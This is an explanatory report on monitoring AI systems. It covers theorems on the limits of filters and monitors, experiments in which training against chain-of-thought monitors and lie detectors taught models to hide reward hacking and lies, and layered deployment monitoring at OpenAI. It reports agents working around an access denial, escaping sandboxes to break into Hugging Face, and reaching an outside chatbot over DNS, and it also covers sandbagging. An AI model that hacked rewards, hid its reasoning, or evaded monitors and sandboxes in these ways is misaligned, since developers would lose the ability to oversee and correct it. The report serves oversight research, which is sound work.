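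These results suggest that a watermark works best against people who copy AI output without trying to hide its origin. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made something, because the maker may have removed the mark or used a model that doesn't add one. *Watermarking* proposes that auditors checking compliance with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the marking of AI content, set separate limits for wrongly attributing content to a model and wrongly clearing it.

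### Filters weaker than the model

Filters screen the prompts an AI model receives or the answers it gives. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some harmful prompts and answers can get past any practical filter. Their proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can make quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have proposed several, based on calculations that nobody knows how to shorten.

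A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects, or it would make the model slow and expensive to run. But for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which no much faster filter can screen out all the harmful ones. In the proof, a harmful request sits inside a puzzle disguised as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

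The result for answers also covers filters that use more computation than the model. For any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a measure of harm under which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. The harm lies in long-term consequences, which may take far more computation to work out than the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers.

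Both theorems show only that such models exist, and the researchers concede that the behavior of the model in their proof is contrived. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that proving they exist is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter needs it to work for every model, regardless of the model's internals. The 2025 version also notes that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

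The researchers also tried 1,097 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, on two small filters. One let through 34% of them and the other 79%. These results show that small filters miss many jailbreaks, but they don't confirm the theorem, because the prompts contained no cryptographic puzzles and a better filter of the same size might have caught them.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety and that government auditors should have access to the model's internals. The proofs don't rule out that a filter with that access could guarantee safety. They also leave open whether a filter that misses the worst cases might stop nearly all the attacks people actually try.

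### What applies to AI monitors

The limit of Sadasivan and colleagues also applies to AI monitors, which have to distinguish harmful from harmless conduct instead of AI from human text. The limit matters only if harmful and harmless conduct look alike in everything the monitor sees. Suppose a monitor reads only an agent's reports on its work, and the reports of agents that sabotage a task are almost the same as honest ones, with a total variation distance of 0.1. At a 1% false positive rate, no such monitor could catch more than 11% of the sabotage, however intelligent it was.

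Now suppose the monitor also sees a log of file changes, and 90% of sabotage involves a change that never occurs in honest work. The total variation distance (TV) between sabotage and honest work is then at least 0.9. Extra evidence can never reduce TV, so a monitor that sees actions, their effects and the model's activations as well as text can have a higher ceiling on detection than one that reads only text. A poorly built monitor may still miss this evidence and fall short of the ceiling.

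Some harmful conduct looks harmless in every record. For example, an agent might plant a security flaw identical to a mistake honest programmers often make. A monitor couldn't tell from the code or its effects whether the flaw was deliberate. It could tell only if the agent's chain of thought or activations differed between deliberate and accidental flaws, and developers can't assume that they do.

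Combining many records can expose an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but rare misbehaviour is still hard to find. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful, and harmful actions differ from harmless ones with a TV of 0.5. The TV per action is then 0.005, and the counting test needs 400,000 independent actions to provide its guarantee. A trace that harmless work never leaves would be far more valuable, because the monitor would need to detect it only once.

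Developers can run the same model on the same task thousands of times, but these runs are informative only if the model behaves as it does in real use. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, more runs only add samples from the wrong distribution.

The developer of a detector for student essays can produce unlimited AI text but doesn't know how each student writes. The developer of a monitor has the reverse problem, with vast records of harmless work but few or no examples of serious sabotage by a deployed agent. In theory, the best possible detector compares a record's probability under the distributions of harmless work and sabotage, so a developer who has to guess the sabotage distribution may fall well short of that detector's performance.

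The theorem on watermarks applies less directly to AI monitoring, because it concerns a signal that an attacker can remove without making the output worse. The wording of a chain of thought may be such a signal, but an AI system can't remove an action that the harm depends on and still cause the harm.

Ball and colleagues' result on prompts is a reason not to rely only on a small monitor, which could miss an instruction that a more capable agent can decode. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning or activations might detect the instruction after the agent has decoded it, and layered systems can pass suspicious cases to a stronger model. But as Ball and colleagues point out, if a monitor is as capable as the agent, people need a reason to trust the monitor. Their result on answers remains a problem even for strong monitors if the harm appears only much later. In that case, a developer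 may have to limit what the agent can do or make its actions reversible.

None of these theorems establishes how often the worst case occurs. An agent that has never had a reason to hide its conduct may almost never produce such a case, so a monitor could do very well in practice. But if a developer trains a model against the monitor, the training searches for those worst cases, and the monitor's miss rate may become far higher than the one measured before training.

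## Training AI models against their own monitors

A developer can take away reward whenever a monitor catches a model cheating on its training tasks. In experiments since 2025, such penalties have sometimes made models honest and sometimes only taught them to evade the monitor.

### How a monitor's verdict becomes a penalty

A common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model make several attempts at the same task and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. A monitor enters this process as a penalty:

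reward = task reward − α × monitor's score

A larger α increases the penalty. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. The model can write a program that works in general, or one that works only on those tests. Writing the second kind is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

Say an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and a hack always passes. The monitor flags a share d of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs α. An honest attempt then earns p − αf on average and a hack earns 1 − αd, so hacking pays better when:

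d < f + (1 − p)/α

If the model solves 30% of tasks honestly, the false positive rate is 2% and the penalty α is 1, hacking earns more reward than honest work unless the monitor catches at least 72% of hacks. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 37%. But the detection rate d is an average over all the model's ways of hacking, and training can shift the model towards the ones the monitor misses. A hack that never triggers the monitor earns the full reward of 1 however large α is, and honest work can match that only on tasks the model always solves.

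A model can score highly either by behaving well or by misbehaving without being detected. Training is more likely to reinforce reward hacking on hard tasks, because honest attempts seldom receive any reward.

### Penalties on the chain of thought

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's hacking was considerably easier to catch when the monitor could read its chain of thought, so they penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning then changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Baker and colleagues also knew which attempts were really hacks, but they used that knowledge only to evaluate the result. As Zhou and Tao (2026) put it in *A Near-Zero Monitor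 Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, they showed that the penalty can suppress visible evidence of hacking faster than the hacking itself.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured both reward hacking and its detection on three tasks, each with a loophole in its reward. The coding task rewarded programs that passed two visible tests, while a hidden third test showed whether they worked more generally. The maths task rewarded the right answer but also any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and was rewarded for any translation that compiled, even one that had lost the statement's meaning.

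The trained model and the monitor were both small open models from the Qwen family. The monitor read the task and the reasoning but not the answer. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Task | Reward used in training | Attempts that hack | Monitor's verdicts that are correct | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 92% | 3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 25% |
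| Maths | Task only | 99% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

On the coding task, the penalty reduced hacking by a quarter and raised real successes from 3% to 25%. But it also lowered the monitor's accuracy from 92% to 28%, which is what a monitor would score by labelling every attempt honest. The model hacked less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then went back to hacking once it had learned to evade the monitor.

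The penalty barely helped on the maths task, and hacking became more common on the Lean task. A repeat of the Lean experiment with Gemma 4, a model from a different family, ended with a 98% hacking rate and 2% monitor accuracy.

These rates don't predict how often a commercial model would hack, because the researchers first trained the coding model on examples of hacking and hinted at the loophole in their instructions for the maths task. Comparing rows for the same task is more useful, since they differ only in whether the monitor was part of the reward.

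### Obfuscation without a monitor

The monitor also did badly in two of the three experiments in which it did not affect the reward. After the model was trained on the task alone, the monitor correctly judged 32% of maths attempts and 16% of Lean attempts. Obfuscation had developed even though the training did not penalise honest reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found the same in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, they asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, they asked the model to judge two responses that people liked equally, but rewarded it for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. In the third, they asked for correct code but rewarded only code that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

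By the end of training, the models hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the models' tendency to reason about what the prompt asks for, even while training shapes their answers to fit what earns reward. This can happen even if the models haven't learned that revealing a hack lowers their reward.

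The monitor in these experiments saw only the task and the reasoning. Counting the words in each answer would have caught every hack on the first task, so the 18% measures how much the reasoning revealed, not how well a developer with all the evidence could detect hacks.

Yan and Hewitt address this by telling the model what the reward actually favours. A language model is given attempts from the training run with their rewards and used to infer the rule behind them. The developer then adds the best guess to the training prompt, and the model being trained begins to refer to it in its reasoning. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Nobody needs to know the flaw in advance, but the method only makes the hacking visible, so the developer still has to stop it.

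### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is to reward reasoning that helps predict the answer. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the fact the monitor needs to establish, such as whether the output is a hack. If δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then:

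0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information, measured in nats, that the reasoning gives about Y beyond what the prompt gives. If it is 0.005, the monitor can gain at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

A developer who doesn't know which outputs are hacks can't measure this quantity, but can estimate how much the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole. The two are related:

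I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers everything the reasoning reveals about the output apart from Y. If the left side is zero, reading the reasoning can't help the monitor. A high value doesn't guarantee that it helps, because the reasoning might reveal which algorithm a program uses but not whether the program is a hack.

The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is after the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the same task:

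information reward = log P(output | own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over the 16 attempts]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.097, and the reward is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1, before adjustments for length and scale. If the output is equally likely after all 16, the reward is zero. A model that always gives the same negative number after varied, honest-looking reasoning therefore earns nothing from this term. If its reasoning reveals the hack instead, the monitor can penalise it.

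The next table shows the results of adding this reward to the task reward and the monitor's penalty. For comparison, it includes training on the task reward with the loophole removed.

| Task | Reward used in training | Attempts that hack | Monitor's verdicts that are correct | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task, monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| Coding | Corrected task reward | 7% | 92% | 78% |
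| Maths | Task, monitor and information | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| Maths | Corrected task reward | 3% | 90% | 24% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and information | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Lean | Corrected task reward | 7% | 79% | 34% |

On two tasks, the information reward worked almost as well as closing the loophole, and on the third it worked fairly well. A model could hack this reward too, for example by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers explained the reward and its weaknesses to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, it openly tried to exploit those weaknesses in only about 1% of attempts.

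A more serious weakness is that the reward depends on how well the model itself can predict its output from the reasoning, so a code that only the model understands would score well. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor yet earned the highest information score. That model then solved few of the equations, but a more capable one might not lose so much accuracy.

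In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the same group later used the reward to repair a coding model that had learned to evade a monitor during earlier training. The repair training used no monitor. It added a limit on how far the model's answers, given the same reasoning, could drift from the original model's, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. The repair raised the share of hacks that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model just to reason at the same length raised the share caught to only 3.9%. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but also flagged 20.1% of honest attempts.

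Some of the lost monitorability is therefore recoverable, although the repaired model still got more than 60% of its hacks past the monitor.

### Why a silent monitor proves little

A developer who trains against a monitor will usually see its alarms become rarer. If h is the share of attempts that are hacks, then:

alarm rate = h × true positive rate + (1 − h) × false positive rate

Training can change both h, the share of attempts that are hacks, and the monitor's true positive rate, so a drop in the alarm rate doesn't show which of them fell. If there are no false alarms, an alarm rate of 1% could mean that 1% of attempts are hacks and the monitor catches them all, or that every attempt is a hack and the monitor catches 1% of them.

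Zhou and Tao observed both kinds of outcome under identical settings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on coding tasks with one visible test and two hidden ones. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because the most common hack on these tasks was a short answer available from the start. Before training, these monitors had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

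The median monitor score at the end was zero in all six runs, so only the hidden tests distinguished the three models that hacked in 9%, 13% and 16% of attempts from the three that hacked in 88%, 93% and 94%. The three that hacked most had learned to settle on the answer after the point where the monitor checked for it.

A third monitor, an activation probe, had the best AUROC before training, 0.78. It failed because the training software read it at a different point in the text from the one where the researchers had tested it. Its score was close to zero from the first step, so it put almost no pressure on the models to avoid hacking, and all three hacked in at least 95% of attempts. A developer who looked only at the score would have seen almost no sign of hacking.

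The penalty applied only to attempts that settled on an answer earlier than the group's average, which made a zero score unusually easy to reach. Three runs per monitor are also too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that a developer needs a way to check behaviour without relying on the monitor.

### When a detector in training produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave studied when using a lie detector in training makes a model honest. They generated 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about something in the model's background information, such as a fault recorded in a company log, and paired each with a true answer and a lie. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal state using 5% of the conversations, then used the detector to help label the rest.

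The model earned 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. This imitates a company where cheap reviewers prefer pleasant lies to the truth, but an expert reviews any answer that the detector flags.

If the detector caught every kind of lie with the same probability t, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for an honest answer once t exceeds one third. In practice, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70%. They had evidently learned to tell lies that this detector was more likely than usual to miss. One model lied in 93% of its answers when the true positive rate was 57%, and in 8% when it was 95%.

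The training method mattered as much as the detector. Models trained with DPO, which Nicks and colleagues used against text detectors, lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates. Here DPO used only the prepared answers, so the detector never scored the model's own lies during training. In the work by Nicks and colleagues, the model wrote the texts that the detector scored, which may explain why DPO was so effective at evasion there.

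GRPO training can also include regularization, a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = reward − β × D(new model, starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 lied undetected about 90% of the time, but lying fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught 91%, β made much less difference. This regularization keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, so it promotes honesty only if the starting model was honest.

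Evasion was incomplete even in the worst cases. Many of the lies that fell below the detection threshold still scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied activation probes designed to detect deception. They trained models on coding tasks with a loophole and varied both the regularization and the size of the detector's penalty. Zhou and Tao, who adapted their software, report that the outcome depended jointly on these settings and the detector's strength. Exploiting the loophole and evading the probe were common when regularization was weak, while honest models appeared when both the regularization and the penalty were strong enough. Zhou and Tao used weak regularization in their own experiments (β = 0.0001), so their results provide little evidence about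 training with strong regularization.

Greater pressure can therefore make a model either more honest or more evasive. A heavier penalty discourages hacks that the monitor sometimes catches, but more attempts give the model more chances to find a hack that the monitor always misses. Regularization helps by keeping the model away from unusual answers, which are more likely to contain such hacks.

These conditions may not hold for the largest models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β, because strong regularization also restricts what a model can learn. Detectors that read a model's internal state get more accurate as models grow, but larger models also learn from fewer examples and might discover a rare undetected lie sooner. In one experiment, a more accurate scoring model led to more deception with the same detector, probably because it gave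 clearer signals about which lies worked.

### Pressure that nobody intended

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought hidden from the graders that set rewards, but AI graders could see it during some of the training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company discovered this by building a system that scans training runs for such errors, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small.

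The AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern. In that evidence, graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other. This rules out a large effect on scores, but not a change in 1% of them.

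A 1% effect could still matter because commercial training runs are so large. Redwood Research thought even a tiny fraction of such a run could plausibly involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on obfuscation. In response, OpenAI ran experiments, all but one of which exposed more samples to the pressure than the training of any released model had. It found no substantial change in the properties it measured, but these didn't include how often a model mentions misaligned goals. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such mentions at about 3%.

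Anthropic has made similar mistakes. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error affected fewer episodes in Opus 4.6's training.

Even with perfect separation, training could make a model's reasoning less informative in other ways. Training based only on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, since the same model writes both. Zhou and Tao cite an experiment in which obfuscation learned this way spread to tasks that weren't part of the training. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on reasoning that has already become less informative.

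Training a model to reason more briefly, which saves money, can also make it harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, 200 steps of such training lowered gpt-oss-120b's average monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training to restore monitorability recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

Some of the change may come from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A developer could therefore keep every monitor out of reinforcement learning and still end up with a model that needs its chain of thought less.

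Earlier OpenAI research is consistent with this. It found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling what their reasoning shows, although this ability declined with more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one. Developers would have to pay more to run the smaller model.

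### Keeping monitors out, or holding one back

The argument for keeping monitors out of training is that an alarm is more useful as information than as a penalty. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising particular content in the reasoning pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. A developer who leaves the monitor out of training can use its alarms to find and close the loophole in the reward. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, correcting the reward reduced hacking to between 3% and 7%, and the monitor was right at least 79% of the time. Penalising alarms without closing the loophole led to far more hacking and a much less accurate monitor.

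That option isn't always available. Yan and Hewitt argue that nobody can check every attempt at a complex task perfectly, so some loopholes will remain. A model trained on a reward with loopholes may exploit them constantly, and its reasoning may become uninformative even if the monitor is kept out of the reward, as happened on the maths and Lean tasks. Keeping the monitor out then does less to preserve informative reasoning than its advocates hope.

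Cundy and Gleave, by contrast, expect developers to use detectors in training because expert review is expensive, and they recommend conditions for doing so. The detector should catch more than 90% of lies on relevant material, regularization should keep the model close to a trusted, honest one, and the training method should give the model little chance to experiment. A second monitor, kept out of training, should check whether the model has learned to evade the detector.

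The last condition is hard to meet. Zhou and Tao cite two studies in which models that had learned to evade activation probes behaved as before and also evaded probes they had never encountered, much as models trained against one text detector often evade others. The hidden tests in the coding experiments worked because they ran the program and didn't depend on what the model wrote about it. Few other kinds of work have such a clear test, and even a held-back monitor becomes less reliable if developers keep selecting models that pass it.

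On current evidence, penalising a model based on a monitor's verdicts is easiest to defend when developers can also measure the behaviour independently, because they can then detect evasion by comparing the verdicts with that measurement. Chain-of-thought monitors are poor candidates for this kind of training because developers rely on them mostly where they have no independent measure.

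## AI monitors watching AI agents in use

Once a model is in use, a monitor has to find the few harmful sessions among millions of ordinary ones. OpenAI has published figures on how it monitors the AI agents its own staff use. The figures show how few alerts such a monitor can raise, but much less about what it misses.

### Five months of monitoring at OpenAI

By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, across tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them in tests that OpenAI staged, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming (the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal).

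In one of the less serious cases, an agent got the error message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It tried to disguise suspicious content and to assemble a piece of code in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

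The number of alerts limits how high the false positive rate could have been. Even if OpenAI had monitored only 10 million sessions and all 1,000 alerts had been false, the monitor would have wrongly raised an alert of this severity in only one of every 10,000 sessions. OpenAI researchers had earlier said in *Monitoring Monitorability* that false alarms from similar monitors had not been a big problem on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

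A monitor may raise few alerts because it misses most misconduct. OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real use. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

### What zero serious alerts can show

Suppose k of the sessions involved serious misconduct, and the monitor had a probability t of catching each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches none is:

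P(no serious alerts) = (1 − t)^k

If there were ten serious sessions and the monitor caught 90% of such sessions, the chance of it flagging none would be one in ten billion, so a count of zero would practically rule out that many. If it caught only 10%, the chance would be 35%, and a count of zero would be unsurprising. OpenAI didn't know what share its monitor catches in real traffic, so the count of zero could mean either that there was no serious misconduct or that the monitor failed to recognise it.

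The errors may not be independent either. If all the sessions came from the same model using the same method, a monitor that missed one would probably miss the rest. The zero would be more informative if testers had staged many different serious cases and recorded how many the monitor rated at the top level.

A count of alerts also covers only the sessions the monitor reads. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which says the company's chain-of-thought monitor was not running on these agents. OpenAI believed the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own product after the event. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent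 Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage as of July 2026.

### The arithmetic of very rare misconduct

Suppose 10 of 10 million sessions are bad and the monitor catches 9 of them. If one alert in ten is to be real, the monitor can raise only 90 alerts, of which 81 are false. The highest false positive rate it can have is therefore:

81 / 9,999,990 ≈ 0.0000081, or about 8 in a million

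This is the same calculation as for payment fraud, but bad sessions are a thousand times rarer than fraud was in that example. The table shows the results at higher rates, assuming a person takes ten minutes to check each alert and works eight hours a day.

| Harmless sessions flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Working days to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.009% | 2,083 |
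| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 209 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 8 in a million | 80 | 10% | 2 |

Two people could check 10,000 alerts in five months, so a large company could handle a false positive rate of 0.1%. Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be a real case, and the studies of alarm operators that Axelsson collected suggest the reviewers would stop trusting the alerts long before they had checked that many.

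A developer can at least check whether a monitor's false positive rate is low enough, because harmless sessions are plentiful. If the monitor raises no alerts on about 375,000 sessions known to be harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 8 in a million. The true positive rate is much harder to measure, because that requires bad sessions.

Published tests of AI systems that read other systems' logs suggest that false alarms remain a serious problem outside OpenAI. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches, so 40% of their alarms were correct. If reward hacking had been a hundredth as common, fewer than 1% would have been correct. The models also caught between 71% and 81% of sandbagging, in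 which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but all the sandbagging examples were artificial.

### What each layer contributes

By October 2026, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, investigating agents and finally people. Each later layer examines what the previous one flagged, and the system also passes on a random 5% of unflagged activity.

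Probes take little compute because they are small and reuse numbers the agent's model has already calculated, so they can check all the text the agent produces. A reviewing model takes more compute because it has to read the session, and an investigating agent may also have to look through files and earlier sessions.

A developer can't start with the last layer because a full investigation costs too much. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI evaluation group METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to analyse what the agents had done. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, so the analysis cost around $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 10 million sessions would cost $3 billion, while investigating 4,000 would cost $1.2 million. Ordinary sessions would be cheaper to investigate, since many of these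 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but investigating only 4,000 would still save the same proportion of the cost.

The next table shows how such a system would handle 10 million sessions, 10 of them bad. The rates are invented, and each automated layer is assumed to catch 97% of the bad sessions it receives. The table leaves out the random sample.

| Layer | Sessions it examines | Harmless sessions it passes on | Bad sessions it passes on, on average |
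|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 10,000,000 | 100,000 (1%) | 9.7 |
| Model-based reviewer | 100,010 | 4,000 (4%) | 9.4 |
| Investigating agents | 4,009 | 80 (2%) | 9.1 |
| People | 89 | | |

Together, the layers in this example have a false positive rate of 8 in a million (1% of 4% of 2%), far lower than that of any single layer. Each layer also misses 3% of the bad sessions it receives, so together they miss about 9%. The first layer matters most for misses because a bad session that the probes don't flag reaches the better and more expensive layers only by chance.

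Real layers would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, because a reviewing model is more likely to flag a harmless session that a probe has already flagged than an ordinary harmless session. A developer who measures each layer's false positive rate separately on ordinary traffic and multiplies the rates will therefore underestimate the combined rate.

The random 5% serves mainly to reveal what the earlier layers miss, which is also why a bank checks some unflagged payments. In this example, it would send the reviewing model about 495,000 extra sessions, almost five times as many as the probes flagged. It is also much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If the probes had missed 59 bad sessions, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if they had missed only one, the chance would be 5%, and the reviewing model would still have to recognise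 it.

Adding layers also takes time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster detection would have made little difference. To prevent damage, developers also have to decide in advance who may stop an agent, or let the software pause it automatically while a person reviews it.

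### How much the chain of thought adds

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a monitor performs when it sees different parts of an agent's record. One version saw only the agent's actions, including its tool calls, their results and its final answer. Another saw only the chain of thought, and a third saw everything. In most of the experiments, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in 2025.

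The researchers built three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. The second used maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor had to find signs of one of those routes. The third, which was closest to the work of a real monitor, included coding tasks that a model could supposedly complete only by cheating, and tasks in which the researchers told an agent to sabotage code in secret.

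For most of the tests, the score was the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone). A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The researchers chose this measure because it does not depend on the base rate, so they could compare models that misbehave at different rates.

The monitor did poorly when given only the agent's actions, far better when given only its chain of thought, and generally best when given everything. Extra reasoning time also helped the monitor more when it had the chain of thought. The benefit of the chain of thought varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but had the least informative chain of thought of the models tested.

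Reading more text can also mislead a monitor. While monitoring training runs, the researchers found a few cases in which an agent's final answer fooled the monitor, apparently because it included text written to get a high score from the grading model. This is a reason to run several monitors that read different parts of the record.

The monitors missed some cases where the agent could misbehave with little planning, such as by claiming to have finished a job after a tool failed. In the other tests of misbehaviour, nearly all the apparent misses that the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels. For example, one coding task required a solution of at most 96 characters, which was supposed to be impossible without cheating, but the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a valid solution with 93. A monitor that correctly judged this solution honest would be wrongly marked as having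 missed a hack.

A high score doesn't mean that a monitor is ready for use. A monitor that flags 99% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones scores 0.98, but in 10 million sessions with 10 bad ones, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors to a chosen false positive rate on ordinary traffic, where they expected fewer false alarms than in their tests. They used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have had an advantage in interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

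### Whether the evidence is getting weaker

Those results come from models released in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has since tracked whether newer models remain as easy to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), includes the main figures.

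The institute used maths problems to measure how much models can do without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition maths student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved only those that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and a model may answer in seconds.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The two studies used different tasks, and Astra is only one model, so the comparison shows only that its result was unusually high. Astra's design may be part of the reason, because it repeats some of its internal computation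 before writing each word. However, OpenAI believes that this has done little damage to monitorability so far.

A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage that way. Competition problems are short and self-contained, while sabotage may require an agent to explore an unfamiliar system and react to what it finds. But the result still weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

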